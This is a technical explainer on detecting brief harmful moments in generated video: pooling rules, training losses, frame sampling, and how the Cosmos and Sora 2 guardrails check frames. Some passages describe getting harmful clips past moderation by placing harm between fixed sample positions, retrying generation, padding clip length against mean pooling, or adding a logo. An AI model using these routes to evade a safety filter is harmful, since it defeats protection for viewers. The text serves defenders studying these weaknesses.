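The pooling rule determines which segments receive a correction in the last step. The derivative $\partial S/\partial s_i$ measures how far the clip score moves when the score of segment *i* moves, and the error that reaches a segment is proportional to it. For the chef clip in 20 segments, with the scores used earlier, the derivatives are:

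| Pooling rule | $\partial S/\partial s_i$ | Wound | Each harmless segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 for the top segment, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | $1/n$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Top-*k* mean, *k* = 4 | $1/k$ for the *k* highest, 0 for the rest | 0.25 | 0.25 for three segments, 0 for sixteen |
| Attention-weighted mean | $a_i$ | 0.6 | 0.02 |

When a clip is labelled "harmful", training pushes its score up. With mean pooling, this pushes up the score of every quarter-second segment equally, whether it shows chopping or the wound. Maximum pooling pushes up only the wound segment's score, provided that score is already the highest. The top-4 mean pushes up the scores of the wound segment and three harmless segments equally.

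Attention has a second route, because the weights change too. If the model computes them from adjustable values $z_i$ with a softmax, the usual way to make weights positive and have them sum to 1, then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i} = a_i\,(s_i - S).$$

A harmful label therefore moves weight towards segments that already score above the clip score, and away from those below it.

For a safe clip, training only lowers segment scores. Maximum pooling affects more segments than the table suggests, because once the top segment's score falls far enough, another segment becomes the top one and is lowered in turn. Over many training steps, the whole clip ends up with low scores.

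### The ranking loss

Sultani and colleagues do not compare each clip score with a fixed target. They take a harmful clip and a safe clip, and train the network to give the top segment of the harmful one a higher score than the top segment of the safe one. If $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the segment scores of the harmful clip and $t_1,\dots,t_m$ those of the safe clip, the loss is

$$L = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \max_i s_i + \max_j t_j\right) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} (s_i - s_{i+1})^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i .$$

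The first term is a *hinge*, which reaches zero only when the harmful clip's top score exceeds the safe clip's by at least 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the hinge is almost always positive, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The safe clip's top segment is a useful comparison because it is the harmless segment that the scorer rates as most harmful.

The *smoothness* term penalizes jumps in score between neighbouring segments, because events unfold continuously. The *sparsity* term is the sum of the harmful clip's scores, and it pushes them all down because most of a surveillance video is uneventful. Sultani and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.00008. They also penalize large network weights and use 30 harmful and 30 safe clips in each update.

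The smoothness and sparsity terms raised frame-level AUC on UCF-Crime only slightly, from 74.44 to 75.41 percent. *Motion-Aware Feature for Improved Video Anomaly Detection* (Zhu and Newsam, 2019) found that the smoothness term harmed training and dropped it. The two terms also assume that harm scores change gradually and that harm fills little of a clip, so they fit poorly when a wound appears for a quarter of a second or a fight takes up most of the clip. The ranking of top segments has lasted better, and *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (2026) still trains with it.

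### One update by hand

Suppose we cut the chef clip into only four segments and pair it with a safe cooking clip. With the scores below, the hinge is $1 - 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8$. The squared jumps in the chef clip's scores add up to 0.19 and the scores themselves to 1.6, so the other two terms, each weighted by 0.00008, add about 0.0001 in total. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, we change each score directly by 0.1 times its gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss, and show the result in the last column.

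| Segment | Score | Gradient of the loss | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef clip: chopping | 0.2 | 0.00003 | 0.2 |
| Chef clip: close-up of the knife | 0.5 | 0.00011 | 0.5 |
| Chef clip: wound | 0.6 | −0.99986 | 0.7 |
| Chef clip: salad | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 0.3 |
| Safe clip: chopping | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Safe clip: close-up of the knife | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Safe clip: frying | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Safe clip: serving | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

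The wound rises, the safe clip's close-up falls, and the other six scores barely change. The hinge drops to 0.6.

A real update changes the network's weights, so segments with similar features have their scores shift in the same direction. When the score of the close-up in the safe clip goes down, the score of the close-up in the chef clip also goes down, although its own gradient is almost zero. A scorer learns about segments that the maximum never selects only through these shared weights.

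### How an early mistake becomes permanent

If two scores in the chef clip are swapped, so that the close-up of the knife has 0.6 and the wound 0.5, the same update raises the close-up to 0.7 and leaves the wound at 0.5. The gap has doubled, so the next round is even more likely to select the close-up. *Unbiased Multiple Instance Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Lv, Yue and colleagues, 2023) attributes the false alarms and missed events it tries to remove to this effect, in which each round of training makes segments that were not selected at first less likely to be selected later.

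Wan, Fang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection via Center-Guided Discriminative Learning* that harmful and harmless segments of the same video have similar scores early in training, so selecting the top-scoring segment will inevitably pick some harmless ones.

This *lock-in* happens when training settles on a wrong segment before fully using the labels, so it can occur even when the labels are sufficient, unlike the confusion between a weapon and an injury that always appear together.

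Safe clips work against lock-in. If many of them contain a close-up of a knife, training will lower the close-up's score more than it raises it, and the close-up will stop being the top-scoring segment. Sultani and colleagues show this recovery on one training video. After 1,000 updates, the scorer gave high scores to both eventful and uneventful segments. After 3,000, the scores of the uneventful segments had begun to fall. The risk of lock-in is greatest when the misleading segment rarely appears in safe clips, which is also when Doran and Ray's guarantee is weakest.

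In a surveillance example from Lv and colleagues, a scorer trained on videos of explosions gave a high score to smoke that appeared before the blast. Such a scorer could raise an alarm at a smoking chimney. In another video, two men vandalize a car, but only one moves much. The scorer detected him and largely missed the other man.

Zhu and Newsam warn that training with the hinge loss can also fail in the opposite way, by treating nearly every segment as harmless.

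### Training on more than the top segment

An obvious repair is to select several segments, so that a harmful one has more chances to be included. Tian, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly-supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Robust Temporal Feature Magnitude Learning*, a method known as RTFM, select 3 of the 32. They also change the basis for selection. RTFM picks the segments whose feature vectors are longest, and trains the network to produce long vectors for harmful segments and short ones for harmless segments. If $x_i$ is the feature vector of segment *i* and $T_k$ now contains the *k* segments with the longest vectors, the quantity to compare is

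$$g_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in T_k} \lVert x_i \rVert ,$$

and the loss is $\max(0,\, 100 - g_k^{\text{harmful}} + g_k^{\text{safe}})$. A score cannot rise above 1, but a vector can keep growing, so the training signal lasts longer. A separate classifier then learns from the selected segments, using the label of the clip for each.

Tian and colleagues tested each component of their method separately on UCF-Crime. Selecting segments by vector length raised the AUC from a baseline of 77.39 to 81.28, and adding layers that combine information across time raised it to 84.30. The method depends on harmful segments having longer vectors on average, and training encourages this but cannot guarantee it. Lv and colleagues found videos where the method failed, including one in which routine maintenance before an explosion set off a false alarm.

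Tian and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the expected gap between harmful and safe clips does not shrink as *k* rises towards the true number of harmful segments, and disappears if *k* grows far beyond it. The best *k* is therefore close to the number of harmful segments, which is unknown. That number is 1 in the 20-segment chef clip and 16 in the fist fight. Wan and colleagues make *k* proportional to the length of the video, choosing a quarter of its 16-frame pieces. On ShanghaiTech, a collection of street surveillance videos, choosing fewer pieces lowered AUC by up to 2.44 points, and choosing more lowered it by 0.37. A fixed share works when events take up similar shares of each video, but no single share suits a set of generated clips that mixes brief wounds with long fights.

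Attention pooling avoids choosing *k*. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse and colleagues (2018) train a network to weight each item in the bag and classify the weighted average of the items' features. Every segment gets at least a small gradient, so a segment showing a wound can still influence training if it ranks second.

Zhu and Newsam weighted the segment scores with attention and used the weighted sums in the hinge loss in place of the two maxima. On UCF-Crime this improved AUC by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the features. In one burglary video, the weighted version detected about 1,100 frames that looked normal out of context and that the version with maxima had missed. Attention does not remove lock-in, because the softmax derivative makes a harmful label move weight towards segments that already score high, including those scored high by mistake.

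### Letting the scorer label its own segments

*Self-training* is another way to address the segments that the first round of training ignored. A developer trains a scorer on clip labels, uses its scores as provisional segment labels (*pseudo-labels*), and trains again on those. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) recommends self-training for finding subtle events that a single round of multiple-instance learning tends to miss.

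*Long-Short Temporal Co-Teaching for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Sun and Gong, 2023) uses a segment's score as its pseudo-label if the segment is in a harmful video and scores above 0.85. Other segments in harmful videos get 0, as do all segments in safe videos, since a clip labelled safe has no harmful segments. The training loss is the ranking loss plus a penalty for scores that differ from the pseudo-labels.

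The scorer may reinforce its own mistakes. If it scores a knife close-up 0.9 and a wound 0.5, the close-up becomes a positive example in the next round and the wound becomes a negative one. Machine-learning researchers call this *confirmation bias*. To reduce it, Sun and Gong train two networks, one on single short pieces of video and the other on three consecutive pieces, and each network learns from the other's pseudo-labels. On ShanghaiTech, both networks improved for three rounds and then got worse in the fourth as they began to fit the errors in those labels. Without timestamps to check accuracy against, a developer would have trouble knowing when to stop training.

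*Cross-Domain Learning for Video Anomaly Detection with Limited Supervision* (Jain, Dabouei and Xu, 2024) uses disagreement in another way. It runs two models built on different features and gives a pseudo-label less weight when the models represent the segment differently. This helps when the two models make different mistakes, but would not if both had learned to react to the knife.

*RoMod* (2026) improves the scorer's starting point. It subtracts the whole video's average features from those of each segment, which removes whatever stays constant, such as the scene, the camera and the lighting. In the chef clip, this would remove much of the kitchen and leave the differences between the chopping, the wound and the salad. The scorer starts from non-random weights, then alternates for three rounds between fitting the labels and reselecting segments. Improving the start makes sense because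 lock-in begins with a poor first selection, but the subtraction could also remove evidence of a fight that fills most of its clip.

Lv and colleagues try to reduce the scorer's reliance on misleading context. Their method tracks the last five predictions for every segment and treats the segments with the steadiest predictions, about 30 percent in their best setting, as confident and the rest as ambiguous. It divides the ambiguous segments into two groups by feature similarity, then trains the scorer both to fit the confident segments and to separate the two groups. If smoke dominates the confident segments but not the ambiguous ones, a scorer that relies on smoke should do badly at separating the groups.

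On UCF-Crime, this raised AUC from 80.67 to 83.66, and adding self-training raised it to 86.75. The method doesn't guarantee that the two groups are harmful and harmless segments rather than, say, indoor and outdoor ones. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on pretrained features to make the split between harmful and harmless segments the natural one.

### Comparing frames with words

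*VadCLIP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses the names of the harms, whereas all the repairs so far discover harm from the videos alone. It builds on CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images to give matching pictures and texts similar features. VadCLIP compares every frame with phrases such as "fighting" or "road accident" and, for each category, averages the *k* highest similarities to get a score for the video. A second branch scores frames as harmful or harmless in the usual way.

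CLIP stays frozen, while small added networks adapt its features and take account of neighbouring frames. Because CLIP already connects frames with the right words to some extent before training starts, the first selection should be less random. But the method requires labels that give the kind of harm in each video, not just whether it is harmful or safe. SafeSora's twelve tags could supply these.

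VadCLIP reached an AUC of 88.02 on UCF-Crime, 12.6 points above the 75.41 of the 2018 method by Sultani and colleagues. Much of that improvement came from better features. When Wu and colleagues used CLIP features in the 2018 method, its AUC rose by 8.7 points to 84.14. A developer who already has the older training loop should probably replace the features before adopting a more complicated loss.

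### A test for scorers that learn from absence

A model can score well on benchmarks and still violate the standard multiple-instance assumption, under which only the presence of something harmful can make a clip harmful. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, designed a test to detect such violations.

Raff and Holt generated bags of synthetic vectors. Every positive training bag contained at least one positive item, and every negative training bag contained a conspicuous "poison" item that never appeared in positive ones. A model could fit the training labels by detecting the positive items, or by treating any bag without poison as positive. The second rule is easier to learn but violates the assumption that a bag is positive only if it contains a positive item. For the test set, they moved the poison to the positive bags. This makes no difference to a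 model that learned to detect positive items, but it reverses the predictions of one that learned from the absence of poison.

If every safe training clip came from a generator that adds a logo, and no harmful clip had one, a scorer could learn to score clips without the logo as harmful. Someone could then get a harmful clip past moderation by adding the logo.

Raff and Holt trained each deep network on 100,000 bags:

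| Model | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net, which scores each item and takes the maximum | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL, which infers a label for each item | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net, which combines the items before the final prediction | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| The attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield | 0.495 | 0.488 |

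A test AUC of zero means that a model ranked every negative bag above every positive one. Raff and Holt count five failures, but Hopfield never learned the training data, so its result is weak evidence of which rule it tends to learn. The other four models clearly failed. They blend information from all items before making a prediction, so a harmless item can lower the score of the whole bag. If a model instead scores each item independently and takes the maximum, adding an item cannot lower the bag's score.

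The results are strong evidence that these designs can learn the wrong rule, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in video, where few harmless objects appear in every safe clip and no harmful clip. Passing the test also proves little, because one older method designed to ignore the assumption passed with a test AUC of 0.998.

Like mi-Net, the original method of Sultani and colleagues scores segments separately and takes the maximum, so one segment cannot lower another's score. Later video methods that mix information across time before scoring lack this protection, so a logo in one segment could lower the score of a wound in another. Raff and Holt did not test those methods. A developer could easily do so by inserting footage from safe clips into harmful ones and checking whether the score of the harmful segment drops.

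### Scores on surveillance footage and film

UCF-Crime remains the standard test for surveillance footage. The other common benchmark is XD-Violence, which has 4,754 videos from films, the web and surveillance cameras, covering six kinds of violence. Researchers usually report frame-level AUC on UCF-Crime and frame-level average precision on XD-Violence. The table gives both as percentages, along with the AUC on just the UCF-Crime test videos that contain an event.

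| Method | UCF-Crime, all test videos (AUC) | UCF-Crime, videos with an event (AUC) | XD-Violence (average precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sultani and colleagues, 2018 | 75.41 | 54.25 | 73.20 |
| Zhu and Newsam, 2019 | 79.0 | 62.18 | – |
| Tian and colleagues, 2021 | 84.30 | – | 77.81 |
| Sun and Gong, 2023 | 85.88 | – | – |
| Lv and colleagues, 2023 | 86.75 | 68.68 | – |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | 88.02 | 70.23 | 84.51 |

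Two newer methods score higher still. The method in *Just Dance with π!* (Majhi, D'Amicantonio and colleagues, 2025) uses five additional kinds of information during training, including body pose, depth and motion, but needs only the ordinary video afterwards. *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Connected Components and Intention Reasoning* (2026) reports a score of 90.33 on UCF-Crime, which seems to be the highest frame-level result from whole-video labels.

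*Decoupled Sensitivity-Consistency Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains one network to be sensitive to changes over time and another to give consistent scores, then combines them. This method reaches 89.37 on UCF-Crime and 87.18 on XD-Violence. Training the same components jointly reaches only 86.18 and 80.22, plausibly because detecting brief moments and detecting sustained events require conflicting behaviour from a single scorer.

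The AUCs on all test videos overstate how well a model locates harm in time. Suppose a model scores every frame 1 in an eventful video and 0 in an ordinary one, so its scores don't indicate when anything happens within a video. If 70 percent of the harmless frames come from ordinary videos, a harmful frame outranks those 70 percent and ties with the other 30, which gives an AUC of $70 + 0.5 \times 30 = 85$. On eventful videos alone, the same model would have an AUC of 50.

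The middle column is therefore the relevant one for localization. On that measure, the 2018 method was only slightly better than guessing, and VadCLIP's 70.23 is a modest improvement. For a reviewer looking for the harmful moment in a clip already known to be harmful, 70 is a more realistic score to expect than 88.

Vision-language models, which take video frames as input and answer in text, can also score segments. *CoReVAD* (2026) uses a general-purpose model with no training on labeled videos. It cuts a video into segments of 30 frames, shows the model eight frames from each, and asks for a score and a description. It also reports a score of 87.68 on XD-Violence for Holmes-VAU, a vision-language model fine-tuned for this task, half a point above the best score from whole-video labels given here. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports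 an AUC of 92.90 on UCF-Crime without training on it, but it gives each video a single score, so the result applies to moderating whole videos and not to finding when harm occurs.

None of these numbers comes from generated video, and weakly supervised scorers transfer poorly even between kinds of real video. Jain and colleagues report large drops in performance when they test existing methods on a data set the methods were not trained on. In one of their examples, a scorer trained on UCF-Crime gave high scores throughout an XD-Violence video. A developer will probably need to retrain on generated clips.

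### From segment scores to intervals

Trimming requires a start and an end, and a list of scores does not supply them directly. Researchers who locate ordinary actions, such as a high jump in a long sports video, have developed a second family of methods around this step. Their training labels name the actions in a video without giving times. The model computes a score for every action in every segment, and the scores for one action over time form its *class activation sequence*. For action *c*, with learned weights $w_c$, a simple version is

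$$A_{c,i} = w_c \cdot x_i .$$

Pooling the sequence, often with a top-*k* mean, gives the video a score for each action, and training compares these scores with the labels. This is multiple-instance learning again, but with several categories. The two families share techniques. Wan and colleagues took their top-*k* selection from action localization, and VadCLIP's table of similarities between frames and phrases is a set of class activation sequences.

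To get intervals, the developer sets a threshold and merges neighbouring segments that score above it. *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Connected Components and Intention Reasoning* first discards any category whose score for the whole video is too low, so that stray peaks in unlikely categories do not become detections.

The main difficulty is *completeness*, or finding the whole event, because a model can often get the label right from only the most telling part. Suppose two neighbouring segments of the fist fight show clear punches and score 0.9, while the other 14 show grappling and shoving and score 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 returns half a second of a four-second fight, for a temporal IoU of 0.125. A threshold of 0.3 returns the whole fight, but also any harmless segment that scores above 0.3, such as one of two people hugging.

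One remedy is to hide random stretches of the video during training, so that the model must sometimes recognize the fight without seeing the punches. Another is to train several scorers side by side and penalize them for choosing the same segments. Both make the model use more of the video, but they can make it use too much. If the hidden stretch contains the only harmful moment, the rest of the clip is safe but still labelled harmful. Hiding is therefore reasonable for fights but not for the chef clip.

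*Background modelling* addresses the opposite error, where intervals include too much. A diving video shows the pool before, during and after the dive, so a model may score segments that show only the pool as diving. A common solution is to add a background category for segments in which no action occurs. In one version, the model makes two predictions for each video, one from all segments and one using learned weights that suppress background segments. Training pushes the first prediction to include the background category and the second to exclude it, so the model must learn which segments are background.

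Safety developers have an advantage over developers of action localization models because safe clips give a model direct examples of background. Most videos in action localization datasets contain some action, so a model trained on them has to infer what background looks like.

Interval scores are much lower than frame scores. Wu and colleagues measured average precision over predicted intervals, averaged across categories and across IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. They used only test videos that contain an event, and a prediction also had to name the right kind of event:

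| Method, with CLIP features | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Sultani and colleagues, adapted to name event types | 3.24 | 11.65 |
| VadCLIP | 6.68 | 24.70 |

At the strictest threshold, 0.5, VadCLIP scored 2.93 on UCF-Crime and 14.31 on XD-Violence. The scores are low partly because it sometimes names the wrong event, so they understate how well it finds harm of any kind. They are still very low for a method with a frame-level AUC of 88.

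Choosing a design by its frame score can also lead to the wrong choice. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of combining information across time on XD-Violence. The design with the highest frame-level average precision (84.87) had an interval score of 20.84, while the one they adopted scored slightly lower on frames (84.51) but higher on intervals (24.70). A developer who plans to trim clips should therefore select models by interval score, which requires at least a small test set with marked start and end times.

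## How short harmful moments are missed by sampling and averaging

When a wound is visible for only a quarter of a second, a clip's score can fail to reflect it for two reasons. Most models process only some of a clip's frames to save computation, which is called frame sampling, so the model may never receive the frames that show the wound. Or the model may score those frames correctly, but their high scores have little effect once they are pooled with the scores of the other frames, which is called temporal dilution. In both cases the harmful clip gets a low score, so the two problems are easy to confuse. They need different fixes, and a fix for one can make the other worse.

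### Frames that never reach the model

Suppose a system takes *N* evenly spaced frames from a clip of *T* frames, and the harm fills *m* frames in a row. The sampled frames are then *T*/*N* apart. If we slide the harmful span along the clip one frame at a time, *m* out of every *T*/*N* starting positions put it over a sampled frame. When the span is equally likely to start anywhere, the chance that no sampled frame shows the harm is therefore about

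$$P(\text{miss}) \approx \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{mN}{T}\right).$$

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, tested a checker of a common kind, which scores 8 of a clip's 97 frames and blocks the clip if any of the eight looks unsafe. Its frames are about 12 apart, so a six-frame wound has a 51 percent chance of falling between them. The formula gives these chances of a miss in a 97-frame clip:

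| Length of the harm | 8 frames sampled | 16 frames sampled | 32 frames sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 frames | 75% | 51% | 1% |
| 6 frames | 51% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 frames | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Sampling always catches harm that lasts at least as long as the gap between samples, so a developer who knows the shortest harm that matters can work out how many frames to sample. For shorter harm, sampling *r* frames per second misses a moment lasting *d* seconds with probability $1 - dr$. One frame per second misses the chef's quarter-second wound 75 percent of the time, while four frames per second always catch it.

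A sample size that was enough for one generation of video models may be too small for the next. Sampling eight frames per clip was unlikely to miss a harmful moment in SafeSora's 8- and 16-frame clips, but it misses the wound in the 120-frame chef clip 60 percent of the time.

The chance of missing a short harmful span also depends on where the samples fall. Many programs sample the first and last frames of a clip, which a randomly placed span rarely includes. A six-frame span can occupy 92 positions in a 97-frame clip. Eight samples that include both ends miss the span in 54 of those positions, or 59 percent. Eight samples placed in the middle of eight equal stretches miss it in 44, or 48 percent. Eight frames chosen at random miss it 59 percent of the time, because some of them land close together.

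Fixed positions are also exploitable, because someone who learns them can place harm between them. Shifting the whole grid of samples by a random amount makes the positions unpredictable and keeps the even spacing, but a user can still try again. If the wound appears at a new random time in each clip and the checker misses half of the clips, someone who generates four clips has about a 94 percent chance of getting at least one through.

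Skipped frames cause some of the misses. Cao and colleagues scored every frame of 107 harmful clips that had passed their checker and found that 35 contained an unsafe frame the checker had not sampled. They chose prompts for harm that unfolds in a sequence, so the share may be higher for brief gore.

Sampling also causes problems in training. If the eight frames taken from the chef clip show only carrots and salad, the model is trained to call harmless frames harmful, just as if an annotator had mislabelled a safe clip. A developer can reduce the problem by shifting the sampling grid each time the clip comes up in training. Over ten passes, about four would include the wound, whereas in moderation a clip is usually sampled only once.

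### Frames that the model sees and averages away

Suppose the model receives the whole chef clip and gives its 20 segments the same scores as before, 0.9 for the segment showing the wound and 0.05 for each of the others. A second clip shows a harmless kitchen scene with slightly more red, and all its segments score 0.10.

| Pooling rule | Chef clip | Harmless kitchen clip |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0925 | 0.10 |
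| Top-3 mean | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Mean pooling gives the harmless clip a higher harm score than the chef clip, even though the model detected the wound in the chef clip. Any threshold low enough to flag the chef clip also flags the harmless one.

The reason is clearest in a general formula. If one segment scores *h* and the other $n-1$ score *b*, the mean is

$$S = b + \frac{h-b}{n}.$$

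The harmful segment's contribution to the score is inversely proportional to the length of the clip. With 16 segments, or four seconds, the chef clip would score 0.103 and rank correctly. With 17 the two clips tie, and with 18 or more the order is wrong, even though the wound is the same and only the length of the salad footage differs. Someone could therefore get a harmful clip past a moderator that uses mean pooling by making the clip longer.

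For the top-*k* mean, *k* replaces *n* in the formula, so extra harmless footage makes no difference. The maximum is the case where *k* is 1.

Under mean pooling, sampling more frames can make the ranking worse. Suppose the model scores single frames, giving 0.9 to each of the six wound frames and 0.05 to each of the other 114. If it samples eight frames, there is a 40 percent chance that one of them shows the wound. The mean is then 0.156, which correctly exceeds the harmless clip's 0.10. The rest of the time, the mean is 0.05 and the order is wrong. If the model scores all 120 frames, the mean is always 0.0925, so the order is always wrong.

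Averaging can also dilute a short event before any scores are pooled. When Sultani and colleagues' method divides a four-minute surveillance video at 30 frames per second into 32 segments, each segment lasts 7.5 seconds and averages the features of about 14 runs of 16 frames. An event that fits within a single run contributes only about a fourteenth of that average. Taking the maximum score over segments can't undo this dilution, so detecting brief harm also requires short segments.

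A developer can find out why a system missed a harmful clip by scoring every frame separately. If a frame that the system skipped scores high, sampling caused the miss. If a frame that the system received scores high but the clip scores low, averaging diluted the high score. If even the frames that show the wound score low, the model can't recognize the harm, and sampling more frames or changing the pooling rule won't help.

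### The price of the maximum

Scoring every frame and taking the maximum avoids both failures. But one mistaken frame is then enough to flag a harmless clip, and every extra frame is another opportunity for a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags a proportion *p* of harmless frames, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among *N* frames is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Even a low error rate per frame causes many false alarms in long videos. At 0.1 percent per frame, the share of harmless videos with a false alarm is 0.8 percent for 8 frames, about 9 percent for 97 frames, and 76 percent for one minute at 24 frames per second.

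Because most clips are harmless, even a 9 percent false-alarm rate is high. In a batch of 100,000 clips of 97 frames, 1,000 of them harmful, the system would wrongly flag about 9,200. Even if it caught every harmful clip, nine out of ten flagged clips would be harmless. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1 percent of clips would require a frame error rate of about 0.01 percent. The usual way to do this is to raise the threshold, which makes the classifier miss more real wounds.

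Real errors are not independent, however. A splash of tomato sauce that looks like blood in one frame looks much the same in the next, so the classifier will probably make the same mistake for as long as the sauce is visible. If errors come in runs of 24 frames, a frame error rate of 0.1 percent causes false alarms in only about 0.4 percent of 97-frame clips, because each affected clip contains 24 errors. Whatever the pattern of errors, the share of clips with a false alarm must lie between the frame error rate, 0.1 percent, and 97 times that rate, 9.7 percent, which is close to the result for independent errors.

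Correlation also makes false alarms much more likely on some clips than on others. A classifier that confuses sauce with blood will flag many pasta clips while making almost no mistakes on landscapes. The average false-alarm rate over all clips hides this, although users who generate cooking videos will notice it quickly.

Dense sampling ensures that the classifier receives frames of a wound, but the same correlation reduces the benefit of checking more of them. If the classifier has a 0.7 probability of detecting the wound in each of six frames, and the detections are independent, it misses all six less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the six frames are nearly identical, it may miss all of them about as often as it misses one, or 30 percent of the time.

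For these reasons, a developer should measure false alarms on whole harmless clips instead of calculating them from the frame error rate. Even finding no false alarms in 300 harmless clips is only just enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent.

### Rules between the mean and the maximum

Several rules reduce false alarms without diluting harm as much as the mean does. The simplest is the top-*k* mean. Suppose the model wrongly gives one segment of a harmless clip 0.6 and the rest 0.05. The maximum flags the clip at a threshold of 0.5. The top-3 mean is only 0.23, so a threshold of 0.3 passes this clip and still flags the chef clip, whose top-3 mean is 0.33. But the same threshold would flag a harmless clip with three segments at 0.35, which the maximum would pass. The top-3 mean therefore reduces false alarms from isolated mistakes but can add them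 when milder mistakes last for several segments.

*Log-sum-exp pooling* moves smoothly between the mean and the maximum:

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{r s_i}\right).$$

The developer chooses *r*. When *r* is close to 0, the result is close to the mean, and as *r* grows, the result approaches the maximum. The chef clip scores 0.11 with *r* = 1, 0.35 with *r* = 5 and 0.60 with *r* = 10. The harmless kitchen clip scores 0.10 at all three values because all its segments have the same score. Even *r* = 1 ranks the two clips correctly, but only by a margin of 0.01.

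Log-sum-exp pooling also helps in training because, as with attention pooling, a segment showing the wound still receives some correction when it ranks second, which reduces the risk of lock-in. Segment *i* receives a share of the correction equal to $e^{r s_i} / \sum_j e^{r s_j}$. With *r* = 5, the segment showing the wound receives 79 percent and every other segment about 1 percent. A larger *r* protects better against dilution but increases the risk of lock-in.

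None of these rules can distinguish a brief harm from an equally brief mistake by the model. If the model wrongly gives one segment of a safe clip a score of 0.9, each rule treats it exactly like the wound. Averaging or softening the scores changes how much one high segment counts, but neither uses the order of the segments.

A *minimum-duration rule* flags a clip only when several frames in a row exceed the threshold. The next table shows how this works for 97-frame clips, assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per frame. The last column also assumes that the classifier detects each wound frame independently with probability 0.8.

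| Flagged frames required in a row | False alarms if errors are independent | False alarms if errors come in runs of 24 | Six-frame wounds detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.4% | more than 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 3 | less than 0.001% | 0.4% | 82% |
| 6 | less than 0.001% | 0.4% | 26% |

Requiring two frames almost eliminates isolated errors and loses very few wounds. Requiring six loses most wounds, because a single unrecognized frame breaks the run. The third column shows that a minimum of a few frames removes none of the false alarms if they come from sauce that stays on screen for a second. Before adopting such a rule, a developer should check how long the false alarms last.

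A minimum-duration rule also needs dense sampling. When the sampled frames are 12 apart, harm must last more than 12 frames to appear in two of them. A system that samples 8 of 97 frames and requires two flagged samples in a row would always miss a wound visible for six frames.

The choice between these rules depends on what happens to a flagged clip. If the system sends it to a human reviewer, a false alarm takes a few seconds to dismiss, so the maximum is reasonable. If the system deletes the clip automatically, requiring two frames in a row seems a better default. The mean is hard to defend for brief harm in either case.

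### How existing guardrails check a video

NVIDIA's Cosmos, a family of video generators for developers of robots and self-driving cars, has a guardrail that classifies every frame of a generated video. An image encoder called SigLIP turns each frame into a list of numbers, which a small network uses to assign the frame to one of several safe or unsafe classes. If any frame falls into an unsafe class, the guardrail flags the whole video.

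This is maximum pooling over every frame. No frame is skipped, and harmless frames can't dilute harmful ones, but each frame is another chance for a false alarm. NVIDIA describes the trade-off between false alarms and misses as a major challenge in training the classifier. To improve this trade-off, the company balanced the training data, which came from real videos and from clips generated to cover rare cases. A vision-language model labelled frames from the real videos, and people labelled a portion of the data as a reference.

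NVIDIA's testers tried to make Cosmos produce harmful clips, and trained annotators rated the results from 1 to 5 on several kinds of harm. The annotators also recorded the first and last frames of the unsafe content, information that SafeSora lacks. They had covered more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos by the time NVIDIA described the work. A developer could use records like these to measure directly how short a harmful moment has to be before a guardrail misses it.

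Many safety checks cover only some of a video's frames. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which introduces a video editor, recommends sampling frames from the beginning, middle and end of each video, then blocking the video or sending it to a reviewer if any frame is flagged. Three frames would miss the chef's wound about 85 percent of the time. For stricter requirements, the paper recommends screening all frames or short stretches of video, which would prevent most of those misses.

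OpenAI gave less detail about how it checked videos from its generator, Sora 2. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), safety models scanned the output frames, written descriptions of the scenes and transcripts of the audio. A reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies could then block the finished video. OpenAI tested these safeguards with thousands of prompts designed to produce harmful clips. For violence and gore, the safeguards blocked 95.1 percent of unsafe videos and let through 97 percent of acceptable ones. Across the six categories OpenAI lists, they wrongly blocked between 0.9 and 5.4 percent of acceptable videos.

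The card does not state how many frames are scanned or how the results are combined. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* mentions only "multiple video frames". Without those details, nobody outside the company can calculate the chance that a six-frame wound would be missed. The 95.1 percent figure also does not separate brief violence from violence that fills a clip. These documents are now mainly of historical interest, since a notice added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) states that the product is no longer available as of April 26, 2026.

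### Two speeds on the same frames

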